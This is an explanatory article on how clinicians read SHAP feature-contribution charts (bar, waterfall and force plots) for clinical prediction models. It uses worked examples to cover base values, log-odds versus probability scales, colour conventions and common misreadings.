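# SHAP plots and other feature-contribution displays for clinicians: comprehension, training and trust

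## What is a feature-contribution display?

A feature-contribution display is a chart that shows how much each patient characteristic raised or lowered the risk predicted by a clinical model. Developers build these charts for clinical decision support systems, which are software that gives a clinician a patient-specific prediction or recommendation. They most often compute these contributions with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a 2017 method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players.

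*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) includes an early example from anaesthesia, a display for a 57-year-old patient with liver cancer. The model puts the odds of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) in the next five minutes at 2.4 times the typical odds. An anaesthesiologist who sees only that number knows to be alert, but not much more. The chart breaks the 2.4 into factors that multiply together: 1.9 for high body mass index, 1.4 for low tidal volume (the gas moved per breath), 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else combined. The researchers wanted this breakdown partly because clinicians may be able to act on some of the factors. Here, they could adjust ventilation during the operation, but not body mass index.

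A feature is one input to a prediction model, such as age, lactate or a symptom. The model turns a patient's features into a prediction, typically the probability of an event. A contribution is the signed amount that an explanation method assigns to one feature for one prediction. A SHAP value is a contribution computed using a rule from game theory.

Contributions need a starting point. This is the base value, the model's average output over a reference group of patients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, describe it as the prediction one would make without knowing any of the patient's features. The reference group is often the training data, as in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, a September 2026 paper on deaths in intensive care. From the base value, the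 contributions lead exactly to the model's output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for patient $x$, $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ are the contributions of the $M$ features. The base value and contributions sum to the output, a property called additivity. Some other methods lack it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one patient and reports its weights. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that a reader can work out the final prediction from SHAP values but not from LIME's weights. The usual SHAP charts (bar, waterfall and force plots) differ mainly in how explicitly they show the contributions adding up to the prediction.

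The choice of reference group can change the sign of a bar. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Many models add up evidence on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, before converting it to a probability. Suppose one such model adds 0.05 per year of age on this scale. It gives the same 70-year-old patient +0.5 for age if the reference group averages 60 years, and −0.25 if the group averages 75.

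### One patient or the whole model

Researchers long considered a model interpretable if they could summarise its behaviour as a whole. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) contrasts this approach with newer methods that explain one prediction at a time. SHAP values are used for both, which causes some confusion because the charts look alike and share a name.

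*Development and explainability of a machine learning prediction model*, a 2026 paper on inflammation of the prostate, shows feature contributions for both the whole cohort and individual patients. The cohort chart shows the average size of each feature's SHAP values across all patients, ignoring their signs, so a long bar means the feature moved predictions a lot in one direction or the other. Force plots for representative patients run from the baseline risk to each patient's predicted risk. A lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, also has both kinds of display. Its summary plot has one dot per patient for each feature, and every patient in the test set has a separate waterfall plot.

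The cohort chart can mislead clinicians about an individual patient. If a feature adds 10 points of risk for half the patients and subtracts 10 for the other half, its average absolute contribution is 10, which doesn't show whether it raised or lowered a given patient's risk. In the hypoxaemia model, the current blood oxygen reading was the strongest predictor of a coming drop across all operations. But in the single operation that Lundberg and colleagues work through, a fall in tidal volume drove the sudden rise in risk, so an anaesthesiologist with only the overall ranking would have looked at the wrong monitor first.

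The reverse mistake is to read one patient's chart as a rule for all patients. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk.

### Shapley's rule, with two findings

The rule answers an old question about teams. Several players earn something together, each is worth more or less depending on who else is playing, and someone has to divide the proceeds. Shapley's answer is to let the players join one at a time, note how much the total changes as each one joins, repeat this for every possible order and average. For a prediction model, the features are the players and the distance between the base value and the prediction is the amount to divide. In symbols:

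$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

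For example, a model might use two findings, A and B. Predicted risk is 10% with neither finding, 20% with A alone, 15% with B alone and 45% with both. The patient has both. The findings can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| B first, then A | 45 − 15 = 30 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

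A receives 20 points and B receives 15, which together make up the 35-point rise from 10% to 45%. Alone, finding A would add 10 points and B would add 5. The other 20 points arise only when A and B occur together, and the rule assigns 10 to each. A reader who sees bars of 20 and 15 cannot tell that more than half of the rise came from the combination.

The example starts from a patient with neither finding. SHAP usually starts from an average patient, because it treats a feature outside $S$ as unknown rather than absent and averages the model's output over the values that feature might take. Suppose half the reference group has A, half has B, and the two occur independently. The base value is then the mean of the four risks, 22.5%. Learning only that the patient has A raises the expected risk to 32.5%, and learning only that the patient has B raises it to 30%. The same rule then gives A 12.5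 points and B 10 points. The base value and the two contributions still add up to 45%, but both bars are at least a third shorter than before.

The size of a contribution also depends on the scale. In the original example, which starts from 10%, A contributes about 1.2 and B about 0.8 on the log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by about 3.2 and 2.3. Lundberg and colleagues chose this scale for hypoxaemia because log-odds, unlike probabilities, don't have to stay between 0 and 1. This choice is why the parts of their display multiply. The sample waterfall plot in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses probabilities instead. For one patient, chest pain type lowers the predicted risk by 0.15 and the ST slope, an electrocardiogram measurement, raises it by 0.14. The same plot could use log-odds, and a chart without a labelled scale is very hard to interpret because a bar of 0.15 means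 15 percentage points on the probability scale but a modest change in the odds on the log-odds scale.

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a uniqueness proof. They require that the contributions add up to the output, that a missing feature receive zero, and that a feature's contribution never fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Only Shapley's division meets all three conditions. However, the proof holds for a given way of treating missing features, which the developer chooses, so both sets of numbers above (20 and 15, or 12.5 and 10) satisfy the theorem. The proof concerns fair division and does not establish that the resulting amount is the one a clinician needs.

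Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The number of feature subsets grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, so software usually estimates SHAP values from samples or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to simplify the calculation.

### From game theory to the operating theatre

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in a paper called "A value for n-person games". In 2001, statisticians applied it to regression to measure the importance of overlapping predictors. In 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used it, with sampling, to explain individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee later showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, have the same additive form, and used the theorem to identify one member of that family.

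Lundberg and Lee also tested SHAP on people. In their example, a "sickness score" is 5 if a person has only fever or only cough, 2 if they have both, and 0 if they have neither. They asked 30 people recruited online how much credit each symptom should get when the score is 2. SHAP gives each symptom 1, because fever adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted after cough, for an average of 1, and the same goes for cough. The most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. But the participants were lay people dividing credit for a tiny model they already understood, so the test is not evidence of whether a clinician can read a chart about a model with forty inputs.

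Researchers applied the method to medicine almost immediately. In a news release from the University of Washington (2018), Lee recalled that anaesthesiologists had told the team they were not satisfied with a prediction alone and wanted to know the reasons for it. In response, the team built Prescience, the system used in the liver cancer example. They released a preprint in October 2017 and published the study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* a year later.

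Lundberg and colleagues built Prescience from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Before an operation, it predicts whether oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower at any point, and during the operation, whether it will do so in the next five minutes. Its model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each prediction uses more than 3,700 features, so the team grouped related ones, such as all the running averages of one monitor signal, before computing Shapley values, and got stable estimates in under five seconds.

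Five practising anaesthesiologists then reviewed recorded cases on a web page, 198 from before surgery and 523 from during it, and used a slider to rate the relative risk they expected. Each had Prescience's help on about half of the cases and only the ordinary data on the rest. Two groups had help on opposite halves, so nobody judged the same case twice. The researchers scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a case that went on to hypoxaemia was given a higher risk than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

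| | Anaesthesiologists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The university's release gives the gains as 16 and 12 percent, though they are points of AUC. The gains are large, but doctors who received help always saw the risk estimate and the explanatory chart together. Because the model was so much better than the unaided doctors, the estimate alone might have produced the whole improvement. So the study, which started the clinical use of these displays, doesn't show what the display itself contributed.

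Other reasons for caution are the small sample of five doctors and the use of recorded cases. These were chosen so that about half of the operations and a third of the time points ended in hypoxaemia, far more than in ordinary practice. The study's best-known figure, 2.4 million additional episodes anticipated each year in the United States, is an extrapolation that assumes doctors currently foresee 15% of events. Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live procedures, and the university said that Prescience was not yet ready for operating rooms.

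### How common the charts have become

Researchers who explain their models now usually use SHAP. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research* (Caterson et al., 2024) found SHAP in 63 of 76 papers published between 2017 and 2023, and LIME in 8. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, found SHAP in 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method, with a marked rise in 2025. SHAP's lead is smaller in reviews that include medical images. *Explainable AI in healthcare* counts SHAP in about 21 of 36 studies and Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for images, in about 12.

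These shares are a poor guide to clinical prediction papers in general, because many of those papers use no explanation method. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found an explanation method in 56 studies (29.5%), most often SHAP. The proportion was lower in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, where 16 of 169 studies used an explanation method and 7 used SHAP. Half of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* explained their models, but 45 of them used feature importance rankings and only 9 used SHAP.

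Many feature-contribution displays describe the whole model rather than a single prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models in intensive care, found 64 studies that used explanation methods, most often SHAP. These studies mostly ranked features across the cohort and seldom explained the prediction for a particular patient. Few connected the explanation to a treatment decision or to clinicians' behaviour.

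The number of papers is a poor guide to how often clinicians see these charts, which are probably far more common in journals than on hospital screens. Caterson et al., for example, surveyed research that uses data from electronic health records, not charts shown inside the record system. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the dominant method in anaesthesia, where clinical work on these displays began, but says the prediction models themselves have largely not been adopted at the bedside.

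### Understanding, trust and reliance

Papers often justify including a SHAP plot by saying that it builds trust. Lundberg and Lee begin by claiming that correct interpretation of a model's output produces appropriate trust, and *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* calls explainability critical for building trust, but neither paper measured trust. The claim also combines several outcomes that need different tests.

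Understanding is whether a person can read the chart correctly. Researchers can test it with questions that have right and wrong answers, such as which feature mattered most, which ones lowered the risk, and what prediction the bars add up to. Collaris and colleagues use a quiz like this and ask separately how people felt about the chart, since someone can find a display clear and still misread it.

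Trust is a user's stated attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, which researchers can observe only in the user's decisions. A clinician may report little confidence in a model and still follow its advice, or praise the model and never change a prescription because of it.

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong. The opposite error, rejecting advice that is right, can also harm patients, and there is a hint of it in the hypoxaemia study. Doctors using Prescience did worse than Prescience alone. Lundberg and colleagues infer that an anaesthesiologist who moved away from the model's estimate was more likely to be wrong than right. That inference is slightly too strong, because AUC summarises the ranking of all the cases. The result shows that the departures made the ranking worse overall,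 not that most of them were mistakes. Still, these doctors would have scored higher by deferring more.

Deferring to a model more often helps only when the model is right. Say a model makes 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a clinician follows 60% of each group. If a persuasive chart raises that rate to 80% for both groups, the clinician follows 16 more correct predictions and 4 more wrong ones. The clinician accepts more predictions and probably trusts the model more, but is no better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

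## How do the three plots show the same prediction?

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will need intensive care within 24 hours. One invented patient is 78 years old, has a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, breathes 26 times a minute and has normal blood pressure. The base value is −2.20 log-odds, a risk of 10%. Lactate adds 1.10, respiratory rate adds 0.60, age adds 0.40 and the normal blood pressure takes away 0.30:

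$$-2.20 + 1.10 + 0.60 + 0.40 - 0.30 = -0.40$$

An output of −0.40 log-odds is a risk of 40%. The conversion from log-odds $z$ to probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot all show these same numbers. They differ in where each bar starts, which affects what a reader can learn from the chart. The descriptions below follow the default settings of the SHAP library, the Python software that implements the method.

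### Bar chart

The bar chart has a vertical line at zero, meaning no contribution, and one horizontal bar per feature starting from that line. The bars for lactate, respiratory rate and age extend right in red, and the bar for blood pressure extends left in blue. SHAP sorts the bars by absolute size, so lactate is at the top and blood pressure at the bottom. According to *bar plot*, SHAP's guide to this chart, the patient's values appear in grey beside the feature names, so a clinician can see that the longest bar is for a lactate of 4.1.

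Bars that share a starting line are easy to compare. A reader sees at once that lactate's bar is almost twice as long as respiratory rate's and almost four times as long as blood pressure's.

The chart leaves out the base value and the output, though. A careful reader can add up the bars to get +1.80 and see that this patient is above the base value, but can't work out the patient's risk. If the model predicted a much rarer event and had a base value of −4.20 (1.5%), the same four bars would lead to a risk of 8% instead of 40%, and the bar chart would look the same.

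The same function draws the cohort chart if the developer passes it many patients instead of one, and then no bar points left.

### Waterfall plot

In a waterfall plot, only one bar starts at the base value. Every other bar starts where the bar below it ended. For the invented patient, SHAP draws these rows:

| Row, from the top | Contribution | Bar starts at | Bar ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +1.10 | −1.50 | −0.40 |
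| Respiratory rate | +0.60 | −2.10 | −1.50 |
| Age | +0.40 | −2.50 | −2.10 |
| Blood pressure | −0.30 | −2.20 | −2.50 |

In a waterfall plot, a mark at the bottom, $E[f(X)]$, gives the base value, and a mark at the top, $f(x)$, gives the output. SHAP's guide to the chart, *waterfall plot*, tells readers to start at the bottom and follow the bars upwards. Someone who starts at the top, as most people do with a page, sees the output first, then the largest contribution, and the base value last. The code in shapiq, a related package with a waterfall function adapted from SHAP's, also works in this direction, starting at the output and subtracting the largest contribution first.

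The waterfall's strength is that it shows how the contributions add up. The reader can follow the path from −2.20 to −0.40 and check that nothing is missing. The reader can also work out a contribution that a paper's text leaves out. *Interpretable machine learning-based predictive model for malnutrition in subacute post-stroke patients* (Sun, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a waterfall for a patient without malnutrition, with a baseline of 0 and an output of −0.694. The text lists five protective contributions, which add up to −0.93. The model has six features, so the sixth, handgrip strength, must have raised the output by about 0.24.

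Lengths are harder to compare than in a bar chart because the bars start in different places, which is one reason SHAP prints the amount on or beside each bar. The order of the bars comes only from sorting by size, though the staircase can look as if the model considered blood pressure, then age, then breathing, then lactate. The SHAP values already average over every possible order of the features.

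Zero also means different things on the two charts. On the bar chart, a bar to the left of zero means that the feature lowers the output. On the waterfall's axis, zero is an output of 0 log-odds, or a 50% risk. All four of this patient's waterfall bars lie to the left of zero, including the three for features that raise the risk.

### Force plot

The force plot is a single horizontal strip. Features that raise the output lie end to end on the left of the prediction, and features that lower it lie on the right, with the largest of each group next to the prediction. For this patient, age runs from −2.50 to −2.10, respiratory rate from −2.10 to −1.50 and lactate from −1.50 to −0.40. On the right, blood pressure runs from −0.40 to −0.10.

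The red segments, which represent features that raise the prediction, are on the left because they are drawn as pushing it to the right, towards higher values. The blue segment pushes it back. Collaris and colleagues point out that readers used to charts where bars on the right raise the output have to reverse that habit.

The position of the base value is also odd. SHAP marks it on the axis at −2.20, which is inside the age segment. The red segments total 2.10 and end at the output of −0.40, so the strip begins at −2.50. It would begin at the base value only if no feature lowered the output. Readers therefore can't follow the contributions from the base value to the prediction, as they can in the waterfall.

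The force plot does show the balance well, with 2.10 of red against 0.30 of blue. It is also compact. According to SHAP's reference page, a static image is 20 inches wide and 3 inches high by default, so it could fit in a strip across the top of a patient record.

The force plot has a clinical origin. An older copy of SHAP's introductory page explains its first prediction with a force plot and traces the design to the *Nature Biomedical Engineering* paper on Prescience. A newer copy uses a waterfall plot instead.

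Collaris and colleagues tried to fix both designs. They redrew the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom, and the force plot with the features that raise the prediction on the right, as if pulling it. When they tested the new versions on lay people, scores hardly changed, so reading direction is probably not the main obstacle, at least for that audience.

### Where the small features go

Four features fit easily on any of these charts, but clinical models often have dozens. By default, a SHAP waterfall plot has at most ten rows, so a model with 40 features gets nine separate bars and a tenth labelled "31 other features". The SHAP bar chart has the same default limit and also combines the rest.

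The combined bar is a net sum, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the invented patient's model has twelve more features, six that each add 0.15 and six that each subtract 0.15, and the developer limits the waterfall to five rows. The output is still −0.40. The absolute contributions of the twelve features total 1.80, more than lactate's, but the row for "12 other features" has no visible bar, so a clinician would reasonably conclude that those features did not matter.

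The force plot, by contrast, draws all twelve of these features, so the red side grows from 2.10 to 3.00 and the blue side from 0.30 to 1.20. The reader can see that the features contribute but can't identify them, because SHAP by default prints a feature's name only if its contribution exceeds 5% of the total absolute contribution. Here the total is 4.20, so all twelve fall below the threshold of 0.21 and are left unnamed. Under this rule, a force plot with default settings can name at most 19 features.

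The combined bar can be large. If 31 minor features each add 0.05, their bar is 1.55 long, longer than lactate's. SHAP still puts it in the bottom row, where readers expect the least important item. In the code for its *SHAP Waterfall Plot*, the R package shapviz combines the small features before sorting, so the same bar would be in the top row. Neither choice is wrong, but a clinician who has used one chart could easily misread the other.

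Some software lets the developer leave some contributions out entirely. H2O's *SHAP Local Explanation*, the help page for a function in another modelling package, lists a setting that shows only the positive or only the negative contributions. For the invented patient, a chart of only the positive contributions would show increases totalling 2.10 and omit the normal blood pressure.

### What red means

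In SHAP's charts, red marks a feature that raises the model's output and blue marks one that lowers it. The colors don't show whether the output is good or bad. SHAP's guides use a model that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, so red marks features that raise the predicted chance of a high income.

For a model of deterioration or death, red happens to match its usual clinical meaning as a warning. For a model that predicts survival or successful removal of a breathing tube, the meaning is reversed, and a high lactate would be blue. A hospital that uses both kinds of model could show the same blood result in red on one screen and blue on the next. The developer can avoid this by changing the colours or by making both models predict the bad outcome.

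Collaris and colleagues suspected that using red for positive and blue for negative causes mistakes, because it is the opposite of the usual arrangement in ColorBrewer, a widely used set of colour schemes for maps and charts.

The colours also vary between packages. By default, the R package shapviz uses yellow for features that raise the output and a purplish red for those that lower it. Sun and colleagues, who did their analysis in R, describe waterfall plots with yellow arrows for higher risk and red arrows for protective effects. SHAP's Python charts use red for features that raise the output, so a doctor who learned on those would misread the protective arrows as signs of higher risk.

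In their cohort chart, in the same figure, yellow instead marks a high value of the feature itself. A yellow dot for handgrip strength represents a patient with a strong grip, which lowers the predicted risk, while a yellow arrow in the adjacent waterfall plot marks a feature that raises it.

### Why log-odds are not percentage points

For an XGBoost classifier, a common type of tree model, SHAP explains the log-odds by default. H2O's contributions likewise add up to the raw prediction before it is converted to a probability. According to SHAP's reference page for tree models, the "raw" output varies by model type and is already a probability for some models. So a clinician can't infer the scale of an unlabelled chart from the software's default.

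Few people would read lactate's 1.10 as 110 percentage points. The smaller numbers are more dangerous because they look plausible. Normal blood pressure has a contribution of −0.30, and it is natural to read that as 30 points off the risk. The real effect is far smaller, and its size depends on what else the reader has already counted:

| Feature | Log-odds | Change in risk, lactate last | Change in risk, lactate first |
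|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | −0.30 | 10.0% to 7.6% (−2.4 points) | 47.5% to 40.1% (−7.4 points) |
| Age | +0.40 | 7.6% to 10.9% (+3.3) | 37.8% to 47.5% (+9.7) |
| Respiratory rate | +0.60 | 10.9% to 18.2% (+7.3) | 25.0% to 37.8% (+12.8) |
| Lactate | +1.10 | 18.2% to 40.1% (+21.9) | 10.0% to 25.0% (+15.0) |

The "lactate last" column follows the waterfall from bottom to top, and the other column adds the same contributions in reverse order. Both go from 10% to 40%, and both are correct. Lactate adds 15 points if it comes first (10% to 25%) and 22 if it comes last (18% to 40%). Other orders give a wider range. Lactate adds 12 points straight after blood pressure, and 24 after breathing and age but before blood pressure.

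The conversion from log-odds to risk follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. A step of 0.1 log-odds changes the risk by about 0.9 percentage points near 10% and by 2.5 points near 50%. The change in percentage points for a bar of 1.10 therefore depends on the starting risk.

The base value has a similar problem. It is the average of the reference group's log-odds, and converting that average to a probability doesn't give the group's average risk. Suppose half the reference patients have log-odds of −3.2 (a 4% risk) and half have −1.2 (23%). The average log-odds is −2.2, which converts to 10%, but the average risk is 13.5%. A clinician who knows that 13 or 14 in a hundred patients on this ward deteriorate could reasonably suspect a mistake in the chart.

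Published papers also get this wrong, or at least leave it unclear. Sun and colleagues describe the baseline in their waterfall plots as the expected risk across the population and give it as 0. The outputs are 3.51 for their malnourished patient and −0.694 for the other patient. A baseline of 0 can't be the average risk in a study where 57% of the patients were malnourished, and neither output can be a probability. If the three values are log-odds, as seems likely, the baseline is 50% and the two patients' risks are 97% and 33%.

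### What developers do about the scale

The easiest remedy is to change the labels on the axis. With the "logit" setting, SHAP's force plot labels the tick marks with probabilities instead of log-odds, but the segments keep their places and lengths. The clinician now sees a prediction of 40% instead of −0.40, which is an improvement, but the segments no longer add up in the units on the axis. For the invented patient, the red segments run from 7.6% to 40.1%, a width of 32.5 points, and the blue segment runs from 40.1% to 47.5%, a width of 7.4. A reader who starts at 10%, adds the red and subtracts the blue gets 35% instead of the predicted 40%.

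A developer can instead compute the contributions in probability from the start, which SHAP offers as an option for tree models. In this example, each of the patient's four features adds a fixed amount of log-odds to the 10% starting point. Shapley's rule averages the change in risk from each feature over all 24 orders in which the features can be added. This gives lactate 18 percentage points, respiratory rate 10, age 7 and blood pressure −5, which add up to the 30 points between 10% and 40%. This is the only remedy here that gives bars in percentage points that are Shapley values and add up to the prediction.

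Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a guide from another explanation library, describes two ways of computing the values. One uses information stored in the trees and needs no further data. The other averages over a background dataset, and only this one can explain a non-linear conversion of the output, such as probability. So to explain a probability, the developer needs suitable reference records when computing the explanation, which may be awkward if the records can't leave the hospital where the model was built.

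Converting to probability also makes the bars less stable from patient to patient. Suppose a second patient has the same respiratory rate, age and blood pressure, but an ordinary lactate that contributes nothing. Respiratory rate still adds 0.60 in log-odds, but its probability bar shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7 because the calculation now takes place on a flatter part of the curve. A clinician comparing the two probability charts might think that the model treats fast breathing as less serious in the second patient.

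The developer can avoid the second computation by scaling all the log-odds bars by the same factor so that they add up to the distance between 10% and 40%. Lactate accounts for 1.10 of the net 1.80, so it gets 61% of the 30 percentage points, or 18. In this example, the result is almost the same as with the proper calculation, but it won't always be. This shortcut fails when the raising and lowering contributions cancel exactly, because there is no distance to divide.

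Another option is to show each contribution as a multiplier of the odds. Lactate's contribution of 1.10 multiplies the odds by 3 wherever it comes in the order. The display that Lundberg and colleagues built for anaesthesiologists used such multipliers. They are exact, but people easily mistake odds for risk. Tripling the odds multiplies this patient's risk by 2.5 if lactate comes first and by 2.2 if it comes last.

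Some designs hide the numbers. In shapviz, a developer can remove the amounts from the bars by setting the text size to zero. This prevents anyone from misreading −0.30 as 30 percentage points, but the bar lengths are still in log-odds, and the reader can no longer check the sum. The reader also can't tell how much the features matter overall, because the software normally fits the axis to the data. If a patient's contributions were one tenth as large as those in the example, the risk would go from 10% to only 12%, but without numbers the waterfall would look practically the same as that of the patient at 40%.

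Percentages of the total have the same weakness, since both patients would get the same figures. The designer also has to choose which total to use. Lactate is 46% of all the movement in both directions (1.10 out of 2.40), but 61% of the net change (1.10 out of 1.80). With the net change as the total, the three raising features come to 117% and blood pressure to −17%, which is hard to explain on a ward. With all the movement as the total, no figure is negative or above 100%, but the clinician sees "lactate 46%" beside "risk 40%", and the two percentages measure different things.

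## What can a clinician conclude from a bar, and what not?

Lactate has the longest bar on the invented intensive care patient's chart, at 1.10 log-odds. A clinician can reasonably conclude that lactate affects the model's output, because the usual version of SHAP gives a contribution of zero to any feature that never does.

A missing bar is less informative, because the model may still use the feature. If a linear model adds 0.05 log-odds for every year of age, a patient of exactly average age still has no bar for age. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, criticise researchers studying clinical trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

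The direction of a bar is also easy to misread. A systolic blood pressure of 80 may well have a red bar, but raising the pressure would lower the predicted risk. Clinicians will read this bar correctly because they know that 80 is low. They have no such knowledge to guide them when a feature is unfamiliar or its effect depends on the rest of the record.

### What if one finding were absent?

In the two-feature example, finding A has a bar of 20 points, but removing A from the patient who has both findings lowers the predicted risk by 30 points, from 45% to 15%. Removing B instead lowers it by 25 points, though B's bar is 15. The two reductions add up to 55 points, more than the patient's predicted risk of 45%.

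The same thing happens on a larger scale with a real model, QCancer, a regression tool that predicts cancer risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to fictitious patients. One of them, Joyce Acorn, is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has a body mass index (BMI) of 30.6. She has had indigestion for a month, has increasing difficulty swallowing and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.90%.

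Rago and colleagues explained this prediction with SHAP and with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Both compare Joyce with a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a BMI of 25. Occlusion-1 resets one feature to that woman's value, leaves the others alone and reports the change:

$$e_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the patient with feature $i$ reset. Subtracting each effect from 31.90% gives the risk that QCancer would predict after the reset:

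| Feature reset | Occlusion-1 effect (points) | Predicted risk after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing, to none | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65, to 40 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion, to none | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking, to non-smoker | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite, to none | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| BMI 30.6, to 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The effects add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. Joyce differs from the baseline woman only in these six features, so her six SHAP values must add up to the difference between the two women's risks, which is less than 32 points.

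The Occlusion-1 figures overlap because the features reinforce one another. Most of Joyce's risk comes from the combination of being older and having trouble swallowing, so removing either one removes most of the risk. Occlusion-1 counts that shared part in full for both features, whereas Shapley's rule divides it between them. Of the orderings that Shapley's rule averages over, Occlusion-1 uses only those in which the feature comes last, which is one in six when there are six features.

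Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides the difference in predicted risk between Joyce and the baseline woman among Joyce's features. Occlusion-1 gives the model's prediction for a patient like Joyce in every respect but one. A doctor deciding on a referral might well want the Occlusion-1 prediction. Rago and colleagues took their threshold for high risk, 3%, from British referral guidance. A 40-year-old with Joyce's other features would still be just above it at 3.2%, while Joyce without the swallowing difficulty would be below it at 1.1%. Her SHAP chart does not give enough information to work out either figure.

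Occlusion-1 has its own weakness because it removes only one finding at a time. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for patients with one or both of two findings, and 10% for patients with neither. If a patient has both, removing either one leaves the prediction at 40%, so Occlusion-1 gives each finding an effect of zero and leaves 30 percentage points unexplained. SHAP gives each finding 15 points.

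Clinicians may also try to answer what-if questions by comparing SHAP values across patients. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model for chronic heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. On a plot of many patients, the value for age rises to about zero at 53, so the doctor concludes that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In one of their examples, the prediction instead falls as age rises with everything else fixed. The plot shows only age's own contribution, but a change in age can also change the contributions of other features, such as angina during exercise.

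This reading is valid for an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature. Logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds. If the intensive care model is too, a clinician can subtract lactate's 1.10 from the output of −0.40 to get −1.50, a probability of 18%. This is what the model would predict if lactate contributed nothing. The same model is not additive in probability, so the subtraction doesn't work on a chart in percentage points.

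### Compared with whom?

Joyce's chart explains why her risk is higher than that of a healthy 40-year-old, a comparison few doctors would choose. If the baseline were a 65-year-old woman with indigestion, the bars for age and indigestion would disappear and the other bars would change, but QCancer's prediction would still be 31.90%.

In the two-feature example, the choice of reference group can reduce a feature's bar to zero. Suppose everyone in the reference group has finding A and half have B, as could happen in a clinic that takes referrals for A. The base value is then 32.5%. For the patient with both findings, A gets a bar of zero and B gets 12.5 points. The prediction still depends heavily on A, since without it the predicted risk would fall from 45% to 15%.

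An average over a research dataset can be just as odd a comparison. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that the "average" patient may not represent typical clinical cases, and its own waterfall plot is an example. The patient's contributions add up to −0.19, which the guide describes as about 36% below the average patient's risk. Those figures imply an average risk of about 53% and a predicted risk of about 34% for this patient. The patient is low-risk only compared with a group in which the model expects more than half to have the disease, so the mostly blue bars might reassure a clinician more than they should.

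### Causes, treatments and protective factors

Clinicians usually care more about the patient than the model, but the bars are a much weaker guide to the patient. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* observes that readers often take important features for causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without noticing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published papers, including that a feature "caused" the prediction to be positive and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its contribution. Neither conclusion follows without strong extra assumptions.

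A bar doesn't show the effect of a treatment. Changing Joyce's record to "non-smoker" lowers her predicted risk by 17.7 points, but this is only the difference between the model's predictions for two records. A clinician can't take it as the benefit of quitting, because a woman who gives up cigarettes today still has a history of smoking, and if a tumour is causing her symptoms, it will still be there.

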